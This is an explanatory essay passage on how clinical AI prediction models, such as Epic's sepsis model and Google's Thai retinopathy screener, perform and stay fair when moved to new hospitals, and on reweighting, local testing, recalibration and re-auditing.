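*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of intensive-care models that warn staff when a patient is about to get worse. It includes models that use machine learning on routine electronic records to predict an event such as death, sepsis or kidney injury up to seven days ahead, before the treating clinician knows of it. It excludes models that read images or free text. Its comparison of accuracy covers only models also tested at a geographically separate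 hospital that had contributed no development data, not just on later patients from the original hospital.

Only 84 of the 572 studies (14.7%) met that last condition, and 82 of those reported AUROC. On average, AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital, with a plausible range of 0.027 to 0.052. A model that scored 0.80 where it was built would score about 0.76 elsewhere. Guessing scores 0.50, so the model would lose roughly an eighth of its advantage over guessing.

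The average change is a poor forecast for any one model, because the changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. A single model can also lose very different amounts at different hospitals. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, list one that scored 0.799 on its original data, 0.763 on one outside dataset and 0.676 on another. Testing it only on the first outside dataset would have shown an ordinary loss.

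The AUROC drop of 0.037 may be an underestimate. Researchers who plan to test a model elsewhere may build it with that in mind, so the 488 untested models could do worse. A model can also fail in practice with little change in AUROC. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 contest in which AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the predictions there were worse than making none on a measure that rewarded timely warnings of sepsis. On the other hand, when a study compared several algorithms, the review recorded the one with the best internal score. The best score is probably partly luck, so some of the drop would have appeared even with new patients from the original hospital.

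Of the 84 studies, 70 used data from MIMIC or eICU, two public American databases, and 36 used no other data. MIMIC covers a single hospital. The average therefore mostly describes models moved into or out of a few American datasets, and it is weaker evidence about how a model would perform at a hospital in Germany or Thailand.

In intensive care, the share of studies that tested a model away from where it was built rose from 7.1% in 2018 to 23.9% by 2023. Such testing is still rare in some other fields. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies published since 2021. Seventeen tested a model in another place or institution, four used an independent outside cohort, and only 12 checked calibration.

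### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that gives every inpatient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic developed the model using 405,000 patient encounters from three health organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

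In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on the university hospital's patients. The hospital was a customer of Epic, so the testers were independent of the developer. They used 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%), and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

When set to alert at scores of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, a false negative rate of 67%. About 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

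In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports that Epic disputed the study. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants many patients flagged, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

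The threshold objection does not explain the low AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The model missed two-thirds of the cases, and with a higher threshold it would have missed more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that a committee at the hospital had chosen a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, for its real alerts.

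The model could have helped the 183 patients with sepsis whom it flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. But it raised 38 alerts for each such patient, and doctors who see that many unhelpful alerts may stop looking at them closely. Epic's point about tuning was stronger, since nobody had yet shown how well a tuned version would do.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Malcom explains in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health system, that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis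 wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

The Epic sepsis model performed differently at other hospitals. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where there were more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, pooled outside tests of several Epic models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65, according to TechTarget. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that individual results have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. That range reflects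 differences between hospitals and also in which of a patient's many scores researchers counted.

### Predicting sepsis or noticing the doctor's suspicion

The original model's inputs included antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the patient's score rises at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 1 pm. A test that counts every score before 1 pm will record a successful prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score rose.

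Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that someone already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, the first such order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The team then evaluated the model three times, each time counting only the scores it had produced up to an earlier point.

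| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition and before any order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hospital could have reported any of the three AUROCs for the same model and patients. Only the last row is limited to warnings that reached doctors before they had acted, and on those the model was no better than chance.

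Some of the fall occurred simply because less information is available early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a basic comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the drop in Epic's model might therefore have occurred without any reliance on orders, and the rest is the best evidence that the model partly relied on them.

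The strictest test may also slightly understate the model's performance. It used each patient's highest score, and patients who never developed sepsis may have had more time to reach a high one, which could help explain a result below 0.5. Doctors also order lactate tests and fluids for other reasons, so some of the discarded warnings might have been useful. All the data came from one hospital. Still, hospitals buy warning systems to identify patients their doctors have not yet noticed, and this study found no sign that the original model could do that.

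### The locally trained version

Epic says it began work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that the company also changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. The new version, released in 2022, is a different kind of model, and a hospital can train it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

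*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at four American health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. The study covered 227,091 hospital and emergency visits. Because score thresholds are not comparable between sites, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases.

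| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

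The original model kept running silently on the same visits and scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new model did better at every site, so easier patients cannot explain the improvement. The original's worst weakness had been the accuracy it lost when only scores from before doctors acted were counted, and the new model lost very little when the researchers applied the same restriction.

The results still varied between sites, even though each site had its own tuned copy of the model. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

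Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at finding infections patients already have on arrival than those that develop during a stay. It did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department, and worse at Michigan and Oregon, which are specialist centres with more complicated patients. Four sites are too few to tell whether the difference is due to when infections began or how complicated the patients were.

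Laboratory speed also mattered, because a hospital with a faster laboratory could get more warnings from the same software. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available yet. The study therefore left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model caught falls from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.699).

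Unless the hospital silenced repeat alerts, staff still had to check 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to catch one case that would occur within the next 12 hours. If each check takes five minutes, that is two to three hours of work per case.

One weakness of the study is that doctors were receiving the model's alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring. Better evidence comes from a hospital group in Massachusetts that ran the new version without showing anyone the scores.

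### The same patients under three definitions

That group was Mass General Brigham. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the model on about 250,000 local visits from 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits in 2024. They then checked the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits that met it | AUROC |
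|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Medicare's hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and the training of this model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The best and worst results differ by 0.09, more than twice the average loss Rockenschaub and colleagues found when models moved to a new hospital. An auditor using SEP-1 and a developer using the CDC's definition could get results that far apart without either making a mistake.

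The choice of patients changed the result even more. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank a very ill inpatient above someone with a sprained ankle, and doing so raises its overall AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the Sepsis-3 figure fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The pneumonia detector's score had risen for a similar reason when researchers pooled patients from two hospitals.

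The model's performance also varied by location within the hospital. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. All three used the same software, sepsis definition and record system, so the differences must come from the patients and what staff had recorded about them.

The hidden scores also allowed a cleaner check of whether the model's predictions depend on doctors' actions. Counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower the Sepsis-3 AUROC, but counting only those from before the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. The new version evidently depends much less on doctors' actions than the old one, though perhaps still to some extent.

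At one threshold that Dutta and colleagues examined, the new version of the model found 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases, and 11.4% of its alerts were correct. It would have flagged about a fifth of all visits. The original version at Michigan also flagged about a fifth, and about the same share of its alerts were correct, but it found only a third of the cases. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and definitions of sepsis differ, but it suggests that the new version catches a much larger share of sepsis cases while its alerts are no more likely to be correct.

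### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

The sepsis models use data that hospitals already collect, but a model that analyses photographs also depends on someone taking a good one. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, had performed very well on stored images. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. It detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the programme's human graders detected 74%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%. The images came from the right population, but the test included only those clear enough to grade.

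For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at eleven Thai clinics as the system came into use. Most of the team worked for Google, so this was not an external audit, but it still found problems. Of 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months, the system rejected 21% as too poor to grade.

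Nurses took the photographs between other duties, often in rooms they could not darken. Bright light shrinks the pupil, so less light reaches the retina and the picture comes out dim. The developers had sensibly set a high standard for image quality so that the system would not grade unclear pictures, but nurses were frustrated when it rejected pictures they thought they could read themselves.

The system ran on remote servers, so clinics also had to upload each image over the internet. Patients queued where the connection was slow. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 people that day instead of the expected 200.

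The original study rules required patients with an ungradable image to see a specialist, even if nothing seemed wrong. For some patients that meant a long trip to a hospital and time off work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part to spare them needless trouble, and accuracy figures leave out patients who declined for that reason.

A system that finds 97% of cases in readable photographs but rejects 21% of all photographs will detect only 77% of cases (0.79 × 0.97). This assumes that each patient has one photograph and that rejection is equally common among people with and without the disease. Whether the cases among rejected photographs are found depends on whether those patients travel for a further examination.

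The later accuracy results were good. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. Google and Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok funded the study. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retina specialists who checked the images.

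The model transferred well. The problems in the clinics came mainly from lighting, internet connections and the referral rule, and retraining the model on more images of Thai patients' eyes would not have fixed any of these. The prospective study still referred 31.5% of its patients, a figure that includes people with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. A clinic planning to use the system would need to know whether its nearest specialists could see that share of its patients.

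### What staff do with a warning

A correct warning helps a patient only if someone acts on it, so the same model can be useful in one hospital and useless in another even if its error rates are identical in both. For example, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, ran a randomised trial of the Epic model's sepsis warning in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland. For half of the roughly 600 patients, a warning appeared in the record and went to a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others.

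The trial used the original version of the model, which had done badly at Michigan. It does not contradict the Michigan result, because it measured how quickly patients got treatment, not how well the scores ranked them. It also tested the warning and the pharmacist together, so it cannot show how much the model contributed. Before the trial, the team had studied every step and person in the hospital's response to sepsis, according to AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*. A hospital that installed the same software without that work would have little reason to expect the same benefit.

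The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence for a different warning system, used in five American hospitals. Patients got antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner when staff dealt with the alert promptly. That comparison is open to doubt because staff may respond fastest to the most obviously ill patients. A randomised trial of another system, in a single emergency department, avoided this problem and found a smaller effect. With the alert, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60% under usual care. The review found inconsistent evidence on deaths and other outcomes.

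Error rates from another hospital leave out much of what a buyer needs to know, such as how staff respond to alerts. If the original hospital had a pharmacist on call for every alert and the new one sends alerts to a screen nobody watches, patients at the new hospital would be worse off even if the AUROC were identical.

### Models that kept most of their accuracy

Some models perform well away from where they were built. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model built at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community provider in Ohio. Across 205,005 visits, its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. The setting probably helped, since emergency departments see many patients who are plainly not septic, and Epic's new model also did best there.

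The reasons are easier to examine in a Chinese study of low blood pressure after surgery. In *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting postoperative hypotension*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a model for people with type 2 diabetes from 34,012 operations at a military hospital in Wuhan. They then applied it unchanged to 2,156 patients at another military hospital 300 km away, which had its own record system and anaesthesia procedures. The AUROC was 0.854 on held-out patients in Wuhan and 0.822 at the second hospital, a drop of 0.032, which is close to the average drop in intensive care.

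Several features of the study probably limited the loss, though the researchers did not test them one at a time. They used the same rules for including patients at both hospitals. They defined the outcome as a systolic blood pressure below 90 in the recovery room, which a monitor can measure, leaving much less room for disagreement than a diagnosis of sepsis. The model needed only 13 inputs, all from routine care. The outcome was also about as common at the second hospital (22% of patients) as in the Wuhan development data (23%).

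The strict rules that made the hospitals comparable also limit which patients the result applies to. The study excluded patients who had only spinal or epidural anaesthesia, had severe liver disease, were due to go straight to intensive care, or had more than 20% of the main inputs missing. A hospital that used the model on everyone leaving the operating theatre would be applying it to many patients whom neither test covered.

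## What can be inferred from an audit done elsewhere

Before buying a system, a hospital or police force may find that someone has already audited it in another city or country. If that audit found a failure, the buyer knows that the system can fail and where to look first. If it found none, the buyer knows only that the system worked for the people in the test, with the equipment and staff available there.

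The cause of a failure found elsewhere is the best guide to whether it will happen locally. The hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted patients' costs wherever it was used, so the disparity they found at one hospital also appeared in the manufacturer's national data. The eye-screening software in Thailand rejected many photographs because nurses took them in bright rooms, so a clinic that can darken its rooms is less likely to have this problem. An auditor who identifies the cause of a failure therefore helps readers elsewhere more than one who only measures its size.

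Calling a model "validated" makes a passed audit sound more general than it is. Collins and colleagues warn that readers may wrongly take the word to mean that the model is approved for clinical use, even though many models that have been through some form of validation perform poorly.

### Reweighting an old result

A buyer whose population differs from the one in the audit can sometimes adjust the result. Suppose an audit found errors on 2% of people in group A and 10% of people in group B. The total error rate is

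(share of A × 2%) + (share of B × 10%).

If 90% of the people in the audit belonged to group A, the overall rate was 2.8%. In a city where group A makes up only 40% of the population, it would be 6.8%. The city can calculate this from census figures before anyone there has used the system. The British laboratory did the same kind of calculation when it reweighted its face searches to match arrests.

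The reweighted total is less precise than the original. If the audit tested 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points for the original total and about 1.8 points for the reweighted total, because most of the reweighted total depends on the 100 people in group B. Two standard errors either side of 6.8% gives a range from about 3% to 10%.

Reweighting also requires that the audit covered every relevant group. Suppose a tenth of the city's residents belong to a group C that nobody tested, and the rest keep the 40/60 mix. The tested groups contribute 6.1 points to the city's error rate (0.9 × 6.8%). Group C could contribute from 0 to 10 points, so the total lies between 6.1% and 16.1%. Only a test on members of group C can narrow that range.

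Finally, each group's error rate has to stay the same. It may change if the members of group B are older in the city than in the audit, or if the city's cameras are worse. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives a sufficient condition for the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates to carry over, which is that people in the same group with the same true outcome give the model the same mix of inputs in both places. A new type of camera breaks this condition even if the patients are identical.

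An auditor can try to meet the condition by dividing people more finely, for example by age and camera as well as ethnicity. But two sexes, five age bands, four ethnic groups and three cameras already make 120 combinations, and most audits would have few or no people in many of them.

### The assumption behind the arithmetic

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when researchers may apply a result from one population to another. In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles has measured the effect of a treatment at each age, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can average the Los Angeles effects, weighting each by the share of New Yorkers of that age. Although the paper is about treatment effects, the calculation for an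 audit's error rates has the same form.

Applying an audit's group error rates elsewhere works only if the groups capture whatever makes errors more or less common. Pearl and Bareinboim show how a similar calculation can go wrong when researchers record language skills as a stand-in for age. Suppose a medical chatbot gives wrong advice to 2% of younger users and 10% of older ones, and reading skill makes no difference among people of the same age. In each of two cities, half of the users are older. The auditor in the first city recorded whether each user scored high or low on a reading test, but not the user's age. Older people made up 80% of the low scorers and 20% of the high scorers, so the audit found error rates of 8.4% for low scorers and 3.6% for high scorers.

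In the second city, people learn to read well at a younger age, and 80% of users have high reading scores. Reweighting the first city's results by reading score gives a predicted error rate of 4.6% (0.2 × 8.4% + 0.8 × 3.6%). The true rate is 6%, the same as in the first city, because the users' ages are the same. The buyer would have got a more accurate estimate by using the first city's rate unadjusted.

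The recorded data could not have revealed the mistake, because neither city recorded age. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that choosing the formula requires knowledge of causes, which statistics from the two populations cannot supply. They propose that researchers draw a diagram of what affects what and mark every variable whose causes might differ between the two places. Leaving a variable unmarked is an explicit assumption that it works the same way in both. If every variable is marked, no result carries over.

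One criticism of researchers is that they prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Auditors often do this when they end a report with a list of limitations. A reader in another country would learn more from a statement of what has to be the same there for the result to hold.

### Fair in one place, unfair in another

A model can keep its accuracy in a new place and still become less fair. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 versions of a chest X-ray model on images from Boston. The versions differed in what they were trained to detect, in their settings and in whether the training method was designed to reduce gaps between groups. The researchers measured each version's AUROC and its fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model missed illness. They then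 repeated the measurements on X-ray collections from elsewhere in the United States and from Spain and Vietnam.

Versions with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high one elsewhere too, but fairness was much less predictable. For each of 16 combinations of a task and a characteristic such as age or race, the researchers calculated how strongly a version's fairness gap in Boston correlated with its gap elsewhere.

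- For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so a buyer could have chosen the fairest version from the Boston results alone.
- For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so versions that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.
- Across all 16 combinations, five correlations were negative and three more were positive but below 0.5.

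The Boston result was therefore a reasonable guide in the other half of the cases. The results on race are narrower than the rest and compare only two American institutions, because Stanford's was the only outside collection that recorded race.

Yang and colleagues also found that fairness corrections made in Boston did not reliably carry over to other places. The share of enlarged hearts that ordinary versions missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some training methods closed that gap in Boston with almost no loss of AUROC, but the versions that best balanced fairness and accuracy there were not the best elsewhere. Versions whose internal features held the least information about a patient's age, sex or race tended to stay fair in new places.

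Schrouff and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Google, studied two examples in more detail. In one, they trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions on 12,024 cases from an American service that diagnoses patients from photographs, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as right if the correct condition was among the model's top three suggestions. In the United States, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points, so an auditor could reasonably have judged the model fair. In Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

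No single cause explained the change. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three of the conditions differed significantly in how common they were, even among people of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed, partly because some cases came with more of them. The Colombian data lacked the medical histories available in the American data. Reweighting by age would have corrected only for the age difference.

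The second case took place within a single Boston hospital. Using its records, researchers trained a model on 17,641 patients in general intensive care to predict who would stay longer than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in the hospital's two heart units. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than others in general intensive care and better ones in the heart units.

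The team then adjusted the predictions so that, in general intensive care, the error rates were almost equal across age groups.

| Largest accuracy gap between age groups | Before the adjustment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| General intensive care | about 7 points | 0.8 points |
| Heart units | about 7 points | 11.4 points |

An auditor who checked only general intensive care would have reported that the attempt to make the model fair had worked, but patients in the heart units would have been worse off than without it.

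Outside medicine, *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used answers to a large US census survey to train a model in one state and test it in the other 49. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study measured fairness by whether the model predicted earnings above that level equally often for different racial groups, not by its error rates. Both accuracy and fairness varied a good deal from state to state. A model adjusted to treat the groups equally in its home state could fail the same test in another, because the adjustment used a separate threshold for each group, and those thresholds suited the incomes and jobs of the home state.

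Results varied much less over time than between places. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly and the fairness measure barely changed. Four fairly calm years are an easy test, and the model might have done worse in 2020. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every fairness result is fragile.

An audit's result can reverse depending on how the population is defined. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) used census records from 29 states and compared a model that predicts employment with a regularly updated version, to see whether updating changed the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people. With the same predictions, the gap shrank by 0.69 percentage points when every record counted equally, but grew by 0.53 points when each record was weighted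 by the number of people it represents. In both calculations, the updates raised the false positive rate for Black people, which someone who saw only the shrinking gap would miss.

### A pass mark from another city

Regulators like fixed pass marks, such as the American 80% rule for selection rates. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) examined whether a pass mark used in one city also works in another when a system makes decisions about people in different neighbourhoods.

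One measure of unfairness compares pairs of people who are similar in the things that should matter, such as credit history. A pair counts against the system if the two live in areas with different shares of a protected group, and the one from the area with the larger share gets the worse decision. Even a fair system will produce some of these pairs by chance, so its score will be above zero, by an amount that depends on the city. For example, if jobs are scarce in one district for reasons unrelated to the protected group, bad outcomes will cluster there. If many members of the group also happen to live there, a fair system will get a high score.

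To find out how often this leads to a wrong verdict, the researchers simulated cities of 800 people, some with a fair system and some with an unfair one. They set a pass mark that 95% of fair cities would meet if outcomes did not cluster by district, then applied it to cities where outcomes did cluster. As an alternative, they set a separate mark for each city. They fitted a model of how a fair system would behave there, used it to generate 499 artificial sets of decisions, and checked whether the city's own score was unusually high compared with the scores from those sets.

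A real auditor would have to estimate where members of the protected group live and how similar people are, so the researchers ran each test both with these facts known and with them estimated.

| | Borrowed pass mark | Pass mark set locally |
|---|---|---|
| Fair cities wrongly flagged, facts known | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| Fair cities wrongly flagged, facts estimated | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair cities detected, facts known | 68.4% | 43.8% |
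| Unfair cities detected, facts estimated | 27.4% | 22.4% |

With the local pass mark, an audit catches fewer unfair cities but also wrongly flags fewer fair ones. Suppose a regulator audits 1,000 cities, 200 of them unfair, and has to estimate the facts. With the borrowed mark, the regulator would flag about 55 unfair cities and 74 fair ones, so most of the accusations would be wrong. With local marks, the regulator would flag about 45 unfair cities and 27 fair ones. Either way, the audit would miss about three-quarters of the unfair cities, and Jafta and colleagues say that a pass is weak evidence of fairness.

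Auditing more residents reduces the errors from using a cutoff borrowed from another city, but many remain. With the facts known, the borrowed cutoff wrongly flagged 25.0% of fair cities with 400 residents and 17.8% of those with 1,600. More data makes a city's score more precise, but it doesn't remove the differences in geography between cities.

If the mark is set locally, someone must also decide how much difference between districts a fair system may show. In the simulations where the facts were known, allowing for finer local differences cut the detection rate from 46.6% to 14.6%. Jafta and colleagues want the regulator to fix this allowance before anyone sees the outcomes, because someone who chose it afterwards could get almost any verdict. Their exact figures apply to one measure in simulated cities and do not show that the 80% rule fails equally often.

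### Local tests and shadow running

The direct remedy is to test the system on local people before using it on them. A hospital with past records can run the model on last year's patients and count the errors. *Beyond AUC* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2026), a review of cancer prediction models, advises hospitals to look for the reason when performance drops by comparing the two places' patients, measurements, treatments, outcome definitions and missing data, and then calculating performance separately for important subgroups. The solution may be to adjust the model, retrain it or use it only for the patients on whom it works.

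Past records do not show whether the live system will receive the same data. Schrouff and colleagues recommend a period of shadow running, in which the software scores current patients but nobody sees the scores, before a model influences care. Staff can find out whether a laboratory result arrives too late to be useful or whether a new scanner produces unusual images. Because the scores cannot affect treatment, the recorded outcomes are those that would have occurred without the model. A hospital group in Massachusetts tested its sepsis model this way.

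Shadow running cannot show how staff will respond to a warning, and patients get no benefit from correct warnings while it lasts. The main difficulty is usually getting enough cases. To estimate a false negative rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, an auditor needs about 384 people who have the disease. If 2% of patients have it, the hospital must follow about 19,200 patients for each group whose rate it wants to know. A clinic that screens 50 people a day, 250 days a year, would need about a year and a half for one group.

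### Recalibration

If a local test shows that a model ranks patients well but its risk estimates are too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate it. The simplest method adjusts all the scores by the same factor until the average prediction matches the local rate. Wang and colleagues cite models of bowel cancer risk that ranked people acceptably but needed recalibration for each country before a doctor could give a patient a meaningful risk estimate.

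Recalibrating to the overall average can leave a disparity between groups unchanged. Suppose a model gives everyone a 10% risk, and the true risk is 8% in group A and 18% in group B. If group A makes up 80% of patients, the average true risk is also 10%, so recalibration changes nothing, although the model understates group B's risk by almost half. Correcting each group separately requires enough local outcome data for each, and permission to use group membership in the calculation.

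Recalibration can also make a system much less useful. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer only when they are confident enough, including one that sorts requests to a virtual assistant. When requests the assistant could not handle rose to 30% of the total, only 75.3% of the system's answers under its old settings were right. Reweighting for the exact new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

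Reweighting did not help when the mix of requests stayed the same but the right answers changed. With a small change of this kind, 5% on the paper's scale, recalibrating on newly labelled examples brought the share of right answers back to 91.3% but roughly halved the number of answers. At 10%, the recalibrated system abstained on every request.

### Monitoring and re-auditing

A system that passes a local test can fail later, so deployers also need to monitor its inputs, the share of cases it flags and, once outcomes arrive, its errors. Monitoring can be slow to reveal a problem. In *Available Guardrails*, it detected a 2.5% change in the relation between inputs and right answers within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. Users would have received the extra wrong answers throughout. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends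 reassessing the system after an alarm, but not taking the absence of one as proof that the old results still hold. Organisations should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, for example by no longer accepting automatic updates or by collecting new test cases.

An updated model needs a new audit even if the population has not changed. Ceross and Zhu cite a long-running clinical evaluation in which updates sometimes narrowed the gaps between groups, sometimes widened them and sometimes made no difference. They recommend running the old and new versions on the same fresh cases, so that a difference in the cases is not mistaken for a difference between the models.

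Chance can make an audit understate how much an update has widened the accuracy gap between two groups. Suppose the old model is right for half the people in each group, so the true gap is zero. In a sample, one group will almost always do slightly better by luck, so an auditor who records the size of the gap but not its direction will record a gap above zero. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the average recorded gap is 2 percentage points. If the update creates a real gap of 5 points, the auditor will on average measure an increase of only about 3. Repeating the audit ten times and averaging the results doesn't help, because each audit has the same bias.

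An audit's conclusion also depends on how the margin of error is calculated. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of updated models and analysed each with two standard methods. The first produced a conclusion in 81 audits, three of them wrong. The second produced a conclusion in 419, of which 43 were wrong, including 13 that showed a reduction of more than half a point that had not happened. A company that wanted good news could choose the second method after seeing the data. Ceross and Zhu recommend that auditors justify their method, decide in advance the smallest change that matters, and publish each group's rates, since a gap can also shrink when results get worse for the better-served group.

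### Is any model ever validated?

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues for the claim in its title, and much of the evidence supports it. Intensive-care models lost very different amounts of accuracy at new hospitals, and Schrouff and colleagues found that a fairness repair failed when moved from one ward to another in the same hospital. A model could pass any number of tests and still fail at the next site.

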